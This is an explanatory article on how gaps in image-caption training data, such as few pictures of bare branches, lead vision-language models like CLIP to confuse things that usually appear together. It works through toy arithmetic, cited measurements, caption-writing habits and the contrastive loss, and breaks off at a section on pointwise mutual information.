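# How gaps in image and caption collection lead vision-language models to confuse things that appear together

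## What does it mean for a model to treat a bird and a branch as interchangeable?

A vision-language model learns from images paired with text. Its developers collect much of this material from the web, where people took pictures and wrote captions for their own reasons. Even a collection of hundreds of millions of pairs can contain very few examples of some ordinary sights. If two things nearly always appear together in the collection, the model may never have to learn which is which.

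Suppose a model's training pictures of birds show them perched in trees. When shown a bare branch and asked what it sees, the model may well answer "a branch". It may also report a bird that is not there, because nearly every similar branch in its training pictures had a bird on it. In the worst case, the model does not distinguish between the two words and uses either one for either thing. This example is an illustration with no known published source. Researchers have measured parts of it, but no known experiment has tested all of it.

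### Matching models and question-answering models

A language model trained only on text learns that "apple" tends to appear with "red" and "delicious". Trott explains in *Vision-language models (VLMs), explained (pt. 2)* that a model trained on pictures as well also learns which images a person might describe as containing an apple. Developers build vision-language models in two main ways, and the bare branch is a different test for each.

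A *matching model* scores how well a text fits an image. The best known is OpenAI's CLIP, which has two networks called encoders, one for images and one for texts. Each encoder turns its input into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. Training adjusts both encoders until an image's embedding is close to that of its own caption and far from those of other captions. Stringham, writing on the MIT Media Lab's website, uses embeddings of 512 numbers and gives an example with birds. BioCLIP, a relative of CLIP for living things, is given a set of bird names and some photographs of chipping sparrows. Ideally, the embedding of the right name is close to those of the photographs, so the photographs can be labeled automatically.

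In a simplified example where each embedding has two numbers, the text "a photo of a bird" is (1, 0), "a photo of a branch" is (0, 1), and a picture of a bare branch is (0.6, 0.8). The model scores each text by multiplying its embedding by the picture's, entry by entry, and adding up the results. The bird text scores 0.6 and the branch text scores 0.8, so the model chooses "branch".

In *zero-shot classification*, a model labels pictures without having been trained on the labelling task. Qu and Xie (2025) describe the steps in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*. The user lists the possible labels and turns each into a caption of the form "a photo of a bird". The text encoder embeds every caption, the image encoder embeds the picture, and the caption with the highest score supplies the label. The score of the *i*-th caption, yᵢ,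 is φ(x)·ψ(yᵢ), where x is the picture, φ is the image encoder and ψ is the text encoder.

The procedure cannot return "none of these". In the AI Weirdness blog post *clip backpropagation*, where every available caption was a poor match, CLIP rated a photograph of the Great Sand Dunes as 53% vanilla sugar and 47% graham cracker crumbs. So if CLIP labels a bare branch "bird" when the only options are bird, car and teapot, we can't tell from the result whether it confuses birds with branches. To test that, the list has to include "a photo of a branch".

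A *question-answering model* takes an image and a question and writes an answer. In *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*, Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026) describe its usual parts: an image encoder that extracts features from the picture, a small network called a projector that converts them into a form a language model can process, and the language model that produces the words. Many open models, including LLaVA, use CLIP's image encoder, as Qu and Xie note, so they can also fail to separate things that CLIP fails to separate. The language model has associations of its own, too. Xu and colleagues mention that its knowledge of "bird" might include a link to trees, branches and nests, learned without images.

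Matching models and question-answering models need slightly different tests. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) give both kinds of model a choice of captions for an image. They take the caption that a matching model scores highest as its answer. For most tasks, they give a question-answering model all the captions at once, as a multiple-choice question. Researchers can also ask a question-answering model directly whether there is a bird in the picture.

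### The four possible pictures

*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) sorts images by whether an object is present and whether the thing that usually appears with it is present. Its example is a fire hydrant and a road. The same sorting for a bird and a branch would give four groups of images, showing both, only the bird, only the branch, or neither.

| Picture | Is there a bird? | Likely supply in captioned collections |
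|---|---|---|
| Bird on a branch | Yes | Plentiful |
| Bird, no branch | Yes | Probably plentiful: birds also fly, swim and walk on lawns |
| Branch, no bird | No | Possibly scarce, above all in close-up |
| Neither | No | By far the most plentiful |

The last column is an expectation, not a count. Many landscape photographs show trees with no visible bird, but pictures that resemble a typical bird photograph in everything except the bird, with one branch close up and in focus, may be rare. People have little reason to take such a picture, and even less to mention that the bird is missing. Kamath and colleagues observe that nobody would write "there are no parrots" under a picture of a dog and a cat, and "no bird" under a picture of a branch is just as unlikely.

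The supply matters because only the two middle rows, where one appears without the other, can be used to tell a bird from a branch. A model that answered "bird" whenever it detected a branch would be right on every picture that has both or neither. Lin, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, describe the same difficulty with camels, which often appear in deserts in photographs. If the question is where camels live, a model can answer "desert" without using the picture, so a correct answer doesn't show that it recognized anything in the image.

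### Three degrees of error

The mildest error is *context dependence*: the model recognises a bird less well when the branch is missing. Hosseini and colleagues measure errors of this kind as a difference between two rates. With a bird as the object and a branch as its companion, the difference is

P("yes" | bird, branch) − P("yes" | bird, no branch),

where "yes" is the model's answer when someone asks whether the picture contains a bird.

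Hosseini and colleagues measured how much worse models recognize birds when branches are missing. They used COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with labels for the objects in them. For each type of object, they had GPT-4 propose up to 32 things that often accompany it. A separate object detector then ranked the pictures by how confidently it found each companion. The researchers asked five question-answering models about the 100 highest-ranked and the 100 lowest-ranked pictures, with three wordings of the question. For "bird", missing branches reduced recognition the most in four of the five models, by 12.7 percentage points in Qwen 3.5, 16.7 in Llama 3.2, 18.7 in GPT-4o-mini and 23.7 in LLaVA 1.6. In the fifth, Qwen2-VL, missing leaves caused the largest drop, 17.3 points.

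These figures probably overstate the effect of the branch itself. They come from comparing different photographs, and a bird without a branch may also be farther away or in flight. Each figure is also the largest of up to 32 candidates, and some large gap will turn up by chance. When Hosseini and colleagues ranked pictures at random, the gaps still averaged between 8.4 and 10.6 points across COCO's object types in the four models they checked. LLaVA's 23.7 is far above that range, but Qwen 3.5's 12.7 is only slightly above it, and Qwen 3.5 was not among the four. The models are also small or, by now, old.

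Not every bird is usually seen with a branch. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs* (2024) reports that one version of CLIP named vultures correctly 87.76% of the time against the sky and only 41.84% of the time against trees. The study had already sorted the backgrounds into an easy and a hard group, so a gap was to be expected, but for vultures the sky is the familiar background and trees make recognition harder. Some use of the surroundings is also sensible, since ornithologists count habitat among the main cues for identifying a bird. Ordinary bird recognition works well enough that Willison (2024) calls it trivially easy, ten years after a comic strip in which the task needs a research team and five years.

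*False detection* is a stronger error. The branch alone makes the model report a bird. The corresponding measure uses only pictures without birds:

P("yes" | no bird, branch) − P("yes" | no bird, no branch).

The two formulas are calculated from different pictures, so a high value for one does not imply a high value for the other. For example, a model might fail to detect many birds in open sky but never report a bird when shown a bare branch.

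The clearest bird example comes from image classifiers, an older kind of model that assigns one of a fixed set of labels and does not learn from captions. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) describes a classifier that labels a feeder "hummingbird" even when no hummingbird is there, including when bees are on it. In its training pictures, the feeder had appeared only with hummingbirds.

There is little evidence that a branch leads models to report a bird that isn't there. Hosseini and colleagues also looked for the object that most increased false reports of a bird in each of five models. They found a different object for each model (a pond, a building, the sky, a feeder and a bush), with increases ranging from 3.0 points for the pond to 18.3 for the feeder. However, the pictures in that test showed other animals, such as cats and cows, so a bare branch on its own had little chance to mislead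 a model. In a further experiment, the researchers took photographs of birds and deleted the patches that contained the bird. Qwen2-VL then reported a bird 12.7 points more often when a branch was in the picture, a larger effect than any other object had. In the other two models tested, a mountain and water had the largest effects. This result only hints that a branch can cause false reports, because models don't normally receive images with holes in them, and Hosseini and colleagues themselves suggest that this strangeness raises the number of false reports.

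The strongest error is *interchange*, in which the model accepts either name for either thing. It would call a bare branch a bird and a bird on open water a branch. A model that reports birds on empty branches but never mistakes a bird for a branch is only making false detections. Neither formula above can show whether a model makes the interchange error, because both cover only the question about the bird. A test for interchange must also include the question about the branch, and it must use pictures that contain one thing without the other, because both names are correct when both things are present.

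In a matching model, treating a bird and a branch as interchangeable would mean giving the texts "bird" and "branch" almost the same embedding. Suppose that, in the invented two-number example, the bird text moves to (0.70, 0.71) and the branch text to (0.71, 0.70). The picture of the bare branch, at (0.6, 0.8), then scores 0.988 for "bird" and 0.986 for "branch". A picture of a lone bird, at (0.8, 0.6), scores 0.986 for "bird" and 0.988 for "branch". The model mislabels both pictures, each by a margin of 0.002.

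No known study has found a model treating birds and branches as interchangeable. The closest published result concerns colours. *When are Lemons Purple?* (2022) reports that CLIP, given a picture of a lemon beside an eggplant, called the lemon purple and the eggplant yellow. It also preferred "purple lemon" to "yellow lemon" as a label. The paper's proposed explanation is that "purple lemon" fits the whole picture better, since "purple" accounts for the eggplant. This result shows a model swapping the properties of two objects in one scene, but not whether it would also swap their names when only one is in view.

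A vivid story can easily be mistaken for a finding in this field. One often-repeated tale describes a neural network that was supposed to spot tanks but had instead learned something incidental about the photographs. Gwern spent years looking for the tale's origin, found no primary source, and concluded that it is an urban legend. He considers the underlying problem real but not that important in current deep learning, which is one more reason to separate the measured parts of the bird example from the imagined ones.

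### "Bias" without prejudice

Researchers describe many of these errors as bias, meaning a systematic error that a model has learned from its data. Bias in this sense need not involve people or prejudice. Hosseini and colleagues use "spurious bias" for a tendency to rely on inessential features of the input instead of recognising the object. Qu and Xie report that LLaVA is biased towards answering "Yes" when a question names things that often occur together in captions, whatever the right answer is. Social bias is a narrower idea, referring to a systematic difference in how a model treats or portrays groups of people.

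Communications of the ACM describes an example from the computer scientist Olga Russakovsky that involves people but not prejudice. A system has to recognise hats and sunglasses, but in its training pictures the people who wear one usually wear the other. To help the system tell them apart, designers can add artificial pictures of faces with only a hat and faces with only sunglasses.

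## Why do some combinations go unphotographed or unmentioned?

A model can learn from a bare branch only if someone photographs it, someone describes the photograph, and the people building the dataset keep both. Researchers have measured some of the habits that keep such images and descriptions out of datasets. Others are inferred, because no known study has asked photographers why they ignore empty branches.

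*Selection bias* is the difference between the scenes that exist and the scenes that people photograph and keep in datasets. *Reporting bias* is the difference between what is true of a scene and what people say about it. If nobody photographs a bare branch, that is selection bias. If somebody photographs it but captions it "first frost of the year", nothing connects the picture to the word "branch", which is an example of reporting bias.

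The real rates are unknown, but invented numbers show how selective photography and selective captioning can combine. Suppose people pass ten thousand branches with a bird on them and ten million bare ones. They photograph one in a hundred of the branches with birds and one in a million of the bare branches, which gives 100 pictures with a bird and 10 without. Their captions mention the branch in 20 of the 100 bird pictures, because the bird is more interesting, and in 5 of the 10 others. Bare branches are a thousand times as common as branches with birds, yet the word "branch" appears in the captions of four times as many pictures with a bird as without one.

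### Photographers

Pictures of animals give the clearest measurements of what photographers include. In *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2023) had expert ecologists check 13,450 pictures of wild animals from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures that researchers use to train and test image classifiers. In five classes of fish (tench, barracouta, coho salmon, sturgeon and gar), 61.6% of the pictures included people, and scenes of fishing far outnumbered scenes of fish in their natural surroundings. Many of the jellyfish seemed to be in aquariums. Some pictures of hartebeest, a kind of antelope, showed a dead animal beside the hunter who had shot it.

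Any explanation of why anglers photograph their catch is a guess, though an easy one. Photographers' choices also only partly explain the percentages, because ImageNet's builders found the pictures through Google Image Search, which influenced what turned up.

Only 1.0% of the bird pictures included people, so people hardly matter as a companion for birds, though they do for fish. The ecologists did not record branches. Luccioni and Rolnick remark that some bias of this sort is inevitable, since butterflies are probably easier to photograph near the ground than at the top of a tree. Perched birds are likewise easier to photograph than flying ones, which would favour pictures with branches.

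Collections made by bird enthusiasts are even more selective. In *9 Ways To See A Dataset*, Sridharan describes NABirds, which contains more than 48,000 photographs of 400 species common in North America. Computer scientists built it with the Cornell Lab of Ornithology, using pictures from birdwatchers and professional ornithologists. The photographs show birds in natural settings, and annotators marked the visible parts of each bird, such as the eye, crown, belly and tail. Pictures without birds don't help distinguish one species from another, so a collection built for that purpose provides no examples for the two birdless rows of the earlier table.

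It can be hard to tell from a finished collection which bias produced a gap. In NABirds, 10,131 pictures are labeled "male" and only 1,163 "female". Photographers may prefer males, which would be selection bias. Annotators may also have found males easier to identify, which would be reporting bias. Sridharan stresses how hard it is to tell a bird's sex on sight, but the totals alone don't show how much each bias contributed.

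### Birdwatchers and volunteer naturalists

eBird, an online database of bird sightings, holds nearly 1.5 billion observations from 820,000 people, according to Thorp's *Birds Through A Knowing Glass*. Thorp describes the identification as the basic unit of birding data. More than 2,000 volunteers review unusual reports, and others draw boxes around the birds in photographs to train Merlin, an app that identifies species. The way this system works suggests that an empty branch gives birdwatchers nothing to identify and volunteers nothing to draw a box around, though Thorp doesn't discuss this case. He does say that birdwatchers' favourite places and species influence the models. Participation also varies by season. In the United States, fewer than half as many eBird users filed checklists on the first Monday of October as on the first Monday of May.

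iNaturalist, another volunteer project, has a much wider scope. Its users photograph plants, fungi, insects and nearly every other living thing, and other users correct their identifications, as a podcast episode, Engelberg Center Live!'s *9 Ways to See a Dataset*, explains. A tree with no bird in it is a perfectly good iNaturalist record.

However, the project also counts traces of an animal as a record of the animal, which makes its labels less clean. The podcast gives the example of a bed that a deer has made out of cracked branches. A user can photograph the bed and record a deer, which produces a picture labeled as a deer with no deer in it. An empty nest would presumably count as a record of the bird that built it. This rule is sensible for mapping wildlife, but it could mislead a model learning what a deer looks like.

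Volunteers' habits affect what models learn. For *DivShift*, Sierra, Gillespie and colleagues (2024) assembled 7.3 million iNaturalist photographs of about 10,000 plant species from the west coast of North America. Volunteers upload more pictures from cities than from wilderness, and more at weekends than on weekdays. A small group of dedicated users records a wider range of species than casual users do. The researchers divided the photographs by differences like these, trained an image classifier on one part and tested it on the other.

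A classifier trained on wilderness photographs was 35.3 percentage points less accurate on pictures from heavily altered land, such as cities, than on new wilderness pictures. One trained on pictures from heavily altered land lost only 11.3 points when tested on wilderness pictures. A classifier trained on casual users' photographs was 23.1 points less accurate on dedicated users' photographs, while one trained on dedicated users' photographs was 4.9 points more accurate on casual users' photographs than on new ones by dedicated users. The mix of species also differed between the groups, which probably explains part of each change. None of these comparisons concerned what else was in the frame, so they are not direct evidence about birds and branches.

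### Caption writers

Researchers knew that reporting bias was a problem for programs that learn from text before anyone studied it in captions. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) used the term for the gap between how common things are and how often people write about them. In about a trillion words of web text, "murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" about 725,000 times. Knext, a program that extracts general claims from text, found nearly a million instances of the claim that people can have eyes, but fewer than 1,600 of the same claim about spleens. A program that uses the frequency of a claim to judge whether it is true will therefore wrongly treat spleens as rare.

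Gordon and Van Durme proposed several reasons for the gap. People rarely state what their listeners already expect, so they don't mention that a man has two legs. They also leave out unusual facts that are too trivial to matter, such as a scratch on someone's left arm. An ordinary branch with no bird on it is both expected and trivial. But people do mention some absences. In another of their examples, somebody might write "The tree had no branches" because trees usually have them. By that logic, people will mention missing birds mainly where they expected some, perhaps at a feeder or a nest.

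Caption writers are selective in the same way. Misra, Zitnick and colleagues (2015), in *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias*, distinguished "what's in the image" from "what's worth saying". They compared COCO's captions with its object labels for 73 object types. The most neglected type appeared in the captions about half as often as in the pictures. For many types, most of the unmentioned objects were small or medium-sized. Caption writers also left out typical properties. In one pair of examples, they called a Vespa yellow but did not mention that some bananas were yellow.

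The distinction can be written as a formula. For a given picture,

P(caption says "branch") = P(says "branch" | branch present) × P(branch present) + P(says "branch" | no branch) × P(no branch).

If people mention a clearly visible branch one time in five, a classifier that learned to predict captions perfectly would give "branch" a probability of 0.2, even though the branch is certainly present. Misra and colleagues therefore trained a model to estimate separately whether a thing is present and whether people would mention it. Whether people mention a thing depends on the rest of the scene. For example, the model learned that people are more likely to mention a fence between a bear and a human than a fence at a soccer game.

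They also measured how much the omissions lowered a classifier's performance, using mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high when a classifier ranks pictures containing an object above pictures without it. A classifier trained on captions learned to treat every unmentioned object as absent and scored 63.7. One trained on the full object labels scored 76.3, and their own method, which had only the captions, reached 66.8. Matching models don't learn from captions in quite the same way, so their drop in performance may be a different size.

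More thorough labelling captures some of what people normally leave out. In *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models*, Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues (2022) looked at things with one dominant colour, such as snow. Each thing's most frequent colour in Visual Genome, a collection of pictures with detailed labels, matched people's judgment of its usual colour 80.2% of the time. The most frequent colour in Wikipedia's text matched only 35.5% of the time. For penguins, it was blue, because Wikipedia has an article on a species called the blue penguin.

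Kamath and colleagues use the philosopher Paul Grice's work to explain why caption writers leave things out. In 1975 Grice argued that people follow unstated rules of conversation, which he called maxims. They give as much information as the listener needs and no more (quantity), say only what they have grounds for (quality), keep to the point (relevance) and avoid being unclear (manner). Gordon and Van Durme had already used the maxim of quantity to explain omissions in text.

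From these maxims Kamath and colleagues predict four gaps in captions:

- **Position.** People write "a cat and a dog" rather than "a cat left of a dog", which gives one animal undue importance and leaves it unclear whose left is meant.
- **Number.** "A group of cats" takes less effort than counting six cats and is usually good enough.
- **Time.** Under a picture of a boy throwing a ball, nobody adds that the ball will fall afterwards.
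- **Absence.** "There are no parrots", under a picture of a dog and a cat, would tell readers something they have no use for and imply that parrots matter.

The last prediction covers the bare branch directly, and the researchers' remarks on position also apply to it. When people do relate two things, they tend to start with the smaller, more movable one, so "a poster above a bed" is more natural than "a bed under a poster". Similarly, hardly anyone would write "a branch under a bird" instead of "a bird on a branch". Even captions that name both things are therefore likely to be about the bird.

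### Paid annotators, and what the captions contain

Kamath and colleagues tested their predictions on the text in four collections used to train several open models. LAION-2B, used to train open versions of CLIP, contains about two billion image-text pairs from the web. Its text is mostly *alt-text*, the description that a web page's author attaches to an image. Paid annotators wrote COCO's captions. The other two collections are the training data of the question-answering models LLaVA-1.5 and Molmo.

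The researchers searched each collection for keywords indicating position ("on top of", "under", "left of", "right of"), time ("before", "after"), counting (the numbers from two to ten, in words or digits) and negation ("not", "n't"). Many matches were irrelevant, such as "jeans under $25", so they checked a sample of 100 examples by hand for each collection and type of information, to see whether the text expressed the information and the picture showed it. They then scaled down the keyword counts accordingly. In LAION-2B, this lowered the estimated share of captions with counting from 8.8% to 1.7%, and with negation from 0.8% to 0.1%.

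| Estimated true share of the text | Position | Counting | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| COCO | 3.7% | 10.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5 training data | 4.7% | 6.0% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Molmo training data | 2.2% | 16.8% | 3.2% | 0.3% |

Negation appears in only 0.1% of LAION's two billion captions, while the word "black" appears in 3.2%. That 0.1% is still about two million captions, but presumably very few of them mention a missing bird.

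The negation figures are rough, and probably too low. A sample of 100 leaves a wide margin of error when only a small share of it is genuine negation. The keywords "not" and "n't" also miss common ways of mentioning an absence, such as "there are no parrots" and "a branch without birds", although Kamath and colleagues did look through samples of the data for keywords they might have missed. Even if the true share were several times higher, it would still be small compared with that of an ordinary colour word.

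The instructions given to annotators affect what captions mention. COCO's organisers told annotators not to describe things that might have happened in the past or future, so its captions rarely mention time. They mention counts and positions much more often than LAION's captions do. Kamath and colleagues suggest that the annotators may have described the objects more closely because they were told not to write about the past or future. A simpler explanation is that COCO's annotators were asked to describe a picture, while people who write alt-text often have another purpose, such as selling a product.

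Molmo's developers asked annotators to mention objects, their counts and their positions. Counting is most common there, though the training data also includes existing sets of questions about pictures, some specifically about counting. The instructions didn't ask for negation, and its share is only 3.2%. When the researchers explicitly asked for negation in their own experiment, people supplied it far more often. So annotators can describe what is absent, but they have little reason to do so unless asked.

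Replacing people with a language model doesn't remove the problem. GPT-4, which learned mainly from human writing, wrote much of the LLaVA-1.5 data. Its text contained position words more often than COCO's captions, but many were wrong, such as "left of" for something on the right.

### Dataset builders

People who assemble web-scale datasets need hundreds of millions of image-caption pairs, too many to check individually, so they rely on searches and automatic filters, which have their own biases.

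According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), OpenAI gathered the data for the original CLIP by searching for image-text pairs whose text matched one of about 500,000 queries, taking at most 20,000 pairs per query. This limit stopped the most popular subjects from crowding out the rest. The collection had about 400 million pairs, an average of only 800 per query, so the great majority of queries probably fell well short of the limit. Such a limit can't add pictures that nobody took or captions that nobody wrote. The search also depended on the text and not on what the picture showed, so a query for "branch", if there was one, could have returned many pictures of bank branches.

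Collecting images by text search can lead people to confuse a thing with its surroundings, as happened with ImageNet's "leaf beetle" class. Leaf beetles are a family of beetles, but when the ecologists in Luccioni and Rolnick's study checked the pictures in that class, 52% were wrong, and most of those showed other kinds of beetle sitting on leaves. ImageNet's builders had found candidates through image search and asked members of the public to confirm them. People who didn't know the family understandably took the leaf to be part of the definition, so the mistake was in the dataset before any model was trained on it.

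OpenAI did not release CLIP's training data, so Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) built LAION-400M, an open collection of 400 million image-text pairs, using an existing CLIP model to choose them. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) describes how LAION's datasets are built. The builders collect image addresses and alt-text from the web, download the images they can, and remove very short texts and images of extreme size. They then use CLIP to measure the similarity between the embeddings of each image and its text. For LAION-400M, they dropped every pair with a similarity below 0.3 (*Multimodal Deep Learning*, 2023).

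A filter of this kind can discard most of the material. The later LAION-5B started with 50 billion pairs and kept 5.85 billion, or about 12%. Much of the discarded material is surely useless, since alt-text often has little to do with the picture. But the filter relies on an older model's score for how well the text matches the picture, and an accurate caption can score low.

A photograph of a bare branch might have the caption "a branch with no bird on it". Kamath and colleagues found that CLIP models tend to ignore negation, so the older model may well score the caption almost as if it read "a branch with a bird on it". Because no bird is visible, the score would drop, and if it fell from 0.31 to 0.28, the filter would remove the pair. The filter could also make the opposite mistake. If the older model already associates branches with birds, a bare branch with the caption "my favourite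 bird" might score just high enough to stay. These scores are invented, and no known study has checked what the filter does to pictures of branches. If it does act this way, a gap in the older model's training data would help create the same gap in the new model's.

### Bare trees and bare branches

The example of birds, trees and branches needs qualifying because trees without visible birds are common in photographs. Landscape photographs are full of them, and millions of the pictures that iNaturalist users upload are of plants. Models can therefore train on many images of trees without birds, and many captions presumably contain the word "tree".

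A gap is more plausible for close-ups of bare branches, but some people have good reasons to take them. Naturalists examine twigs and buds to identify trees in winter, and shops that sell decorative branches need to show them to customers. The number of these pictures in a collection like LAION is unknown.

Branches may appear in photos more often than in captions. An iNaturalist user who photographs a branch gives the name of the species, perhaps "white oak", and doesn't need to write "branch". Someone who photographs a robin on a branch will probably write only "robin", since the branch is part of the background. A model may therefore train on many pictures of branches that are labeled only with the name of a tree or a bird.

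## How does a missing combination lead a model to merge two concepts?

Training changes a model to reduce its errors on the pictures in its collection, so it does little to remove a mistake that hardly any of those pictures expose. Treating a branch as a sign of a bird could be such a mistake, and a small invented collection shows how rarely it would cause an error.

### A shortcut that is nearly always right

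The invented collection has 1,000 pictures, mostly of birds on branches. A model has to classify each picture by whether it contains a bird. The table shows how well two shortcuts would perform on this task.

| Picture | Number | "Branch means bird" | "Bird or branch means bird" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird and branch | 900 | Right | Right |
| Bird only | 50 | Wrong | Right |
| Branch only | 5 | Wrong | Wrong |
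| Neither | 45 | Right | Right |
| Total right | | 945 (94.5%) | 995 (99.5%) |

The shortcut "branch means bird" is right 94.5% of the time, but a model that always answered "bird" would be right 95% of the time. The 50 pictures of birds without branches count against the shortcut, so training would probably move the model away from it.

The looser rule, "bird or branch means bird", is more worrying. A model that follows it recognises birds and is wrong only on the five bare branches, so learning that a branch alone is not enough would raise its accuracy by just half a percentage point.

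Now suppose someone adds 300 pictures of bare branches. "Branch means bird" is still right on 945 pictures, but that is now only 72.7% of the 1,300 total. The looser rule's accuracy falls from 99.5% to 76.5%. Although the new pictures contain no birds, they lower the accuracy of a model that confuses branches with birds.

### How a bird and a branch share the credit

A very simple model shows what happens in the extreme case, where the two things never appear apart. For each picture it receives two numbers. The first, x₁, is 1 if the picture has feathers and a beak, and the second, x₂, is 1 if it has a branch. Otherwise they are 0. The model multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to get a score for "bird":

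score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂.

The target, y, is 1 if there is a bird and 0 if not, and the error is the square of the difference between the score and the target. Gradient descent, the standard way to train such models, starts from some initial weights and repeatedly changes each one slightly to reduce the error. For a given picture, the changes are proportional to

(y − score) × x₁ for w₁, and (y − score) × x₂ for w₂.

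If the bird and the branch always appear together, x₁ equals x₂ in every picture, so both weights change by the same amount. If both start at zero, they stay equal. The error disappears when the weights add up to 1, so each ends at one half. A bird on a branch then scores 1 for "bird", which is correct, but a bare branch and a bird in the open sky both score 0.5.

Other weights would fit the pictures equally well, including 1 for the bird and 0 for the branch. The equal split depends on the starting point, the training method, and both signals being equally strong. If x₂ were 2 whenever a branch was present, perhaps because the branch is large and sharp and the bird is small, the weights would end at 0.2 for the bird and 0.4 for the branch. A bare branch would then score 0.4 × 2 = 0.8.

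If the training set includes one picture of a bare branch with a target of 0, the only weights that fit every picture exactly are 1 for the bird and 0 for the branch. But gradient descent may take a long time to find them. If 999 pictures show both things and one shows a bare branch, the model learns the sum of the weights about 4,000 times as fast as it learns how to divide that sum between the bird and the branch. If training stops early, the branch keeps part of the weight.

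A picture of a bird without a branch would also settle the weights, since it can score 1 only if the bird's weight is 1. The 50 such pictures in the invented collection should therefore be enough to keep the model from mistaking a bare branch for a bird. But a real network can do more than add up weighted features. It can also represent the looser rule that either a bird or a branch is enough, and only pictures of bare branches contradict that rule.

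### The word "branch"

Captions make the problem worse. Suppose that only 90 of the 900 captions for birds on branches mention the branch, while all five captions for bare branches do. The word "branch" then appears with 95 pictures, 90 of which (94.7%) contain a bird, so a model would learn the word almost entirely from pictures of birds. All 95 pictures contain a branch, so the correct meaning fits only five more pictures than the wrong meaning, "bird".

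If training only moved each caption's embedding towards its picture's embedding, a matching model would place the word "branch" near the average of the pictures whose captions use it. We can represent each picture by two numbers, the first for a bird and the second for a branch. A bird on a branch is (1, 1) and a bare branch is (0, 1), so the 95 pictures with "branch" in their captions average (0.947, 1). If the captions of all 950 bird pictures say "bird", those pictures average (1, 0.947).

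Scaled to a length of 1, the embedding of "branch" becomes (0.69, 0.73) and that of "bird" becomes (0.73, 0.69), so the two have nearly merged. A bare branch scores 0.73 for "branch" and 0.69 for "bird", so the model's output is still correct, but by a margin of only 0.04. With the 300 extra bare branches, each with "branch" in its caption, the embedding of "branch" would be (0.22, 0.98) and the margin would grow to 0.29.

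If two things always appeared together in pictures, and captions always named both, their averages would be identical. The model could then mistake one for the other.

### How the contrastive loss separates captions

Training also pushes captions away from the wrong pictures, which can keep two words from merging. Whether it does depends on which pictures and captions the model compares. CLIP trains on one group of pairs at a time, called a batch, and compares every picture in the batch with every caption. Qu and Xie give the formula for the error that training reduces, known as the contrastive loss. If sᵢⱼ is the score of picture *i* with caption *j*, it is

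loss = −(1/N) Σᵢ ln [ exp(sᵢᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/T) ] − (1/N) Σⱼ ln [ exp(sⱼⱼ/T) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢⱼ/T) ].

- **N** is the number of pairs in the batch.
- **sᵢᵢ** is the score of a picture with its own caption.
- **T**, the temperature, sets how much a difference in scores matters. A small T magnifies differences.
- **The first fraction** compares the picture's own caption with all the captions in the batch. It works like the probability that the model would pick the right caption.
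- **−ln** turns the fraction into a penalty. The penalty is 0 if the fraction is 1, and about 0.69 if it is one half.
- **The second half** of the formula does the same in the other direction, choosing a picture for each caption.

The penalty depends on which other captions are in the batch. In the merged embeddings invented earlier, a bare branch scored 0.986 for "branch" and 0.988 for "bird". Suppose the temperature is 0.1 and the batch has two pairs. If the other caption is "a red car", with a score of 0.1, the fraction for the bare branch is 0.9999 and its penalty is 0.0001. If the other caption is "a bird", the fraction is 0.495 and the penalty is 0.70. The model confuses birds and branches equally in both batches, but the penalty is large only when "a bird" is among the captions.

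Real batches are much bigger. OpenAI trained the original CLIP on 32,768 pairs at a time, according to *Is CLIP ideal?* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2025). A batch that size will usually include some captions about birds, but it is less likely to include a bare branch. If one pair in a million shows a bare branch and has the word "branch" in its caption, only about one batch in 31 will contain such a pair.

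Even when a batch includes a bare branch, that pair has little influence on the model. Suppose the batch has 33 captions about birds, and the model can't tell any of them from the right caption. The penalty for the bare branch is about ln 34, or 3.5, but the formula divides it by the batch size, 32,768, so it adds only about 0.0001 to the loss. A larger batch would contain a bare branch more often, but the formula would also divide its penalty by a larger number, and bare branches would still be one pair in a million.

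### Is the training task too easy?

Some researchers attribute more of the problem to the training task. In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) tested how much a model needs to understand to match pictures with captions. They reordered the words in captions from COCO and Flickr30k, another collection of captioned photographs. In one version, "the grass is eating the horse" becomes "eating the grass horse the". Most models found the matching picture or caption almost as well as before. They also did nearly as well when the researchers cut the pictures into rows, columns or nine rectangles and shuffled the pieces.

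A model can therefore match images to captions by treating each caption as a *bag of words*, an unordered list of the things it mentions. Contrastive training uses the same matching task, so Yuksekgonul and colleagues suggest that it does little to teach models how the words fit together. This is a hypothesis, because they tested trained models on two fairly small collections and did not examine the models' training batches.

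Lo (2026), in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, calculates how small the incentive is. The paper is about *binding*, which means connecting each property to the right object, as in telling "a red car and a blue dog" from "a blue car and a red dog". Lo uses a simplified loss, in which the model compares the right caption with one wrong caption at a time. In a share π of cases, the wrong caption is deliberately the same caption with the properties swapped. In a further share, π′, a randomly chosen caption happens to contain the same words. Lo proves that a bag-of-words model's loss exceeds that of a model that binds correctly by at most

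(π + π′) × ln 2,

plus a term that is tiny if unrelated captions are easy to reject. If one wrong caption in 10,000 has the same words as the right one, the limit is about 0.00007. Lo expects both shares to be close to zero in web-scale training. A model with unlimited capacity would still do best by learning to bind, but almost all of the improvement in its loss would come from recognising the words.

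Lo's proof covers swapped properties, so it doesn't directly show how often a model will mistake a branch for a bird. Similar reasoning applies, though, because the loss can correct a mistake only if some comparison in a batch exposes it. How often that happens, and therefore whether the task is too easy, depends on the pictures and captions as well as on the loss.

### Pointwise mutual information

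To study such gaps in a large collection, researchers need a number for how strongly two things go together. A simple count of the captions that mention both is misleading, since two common words will often occur together by chance. *Pointwise mutual information*, or PMI, corrects for this:

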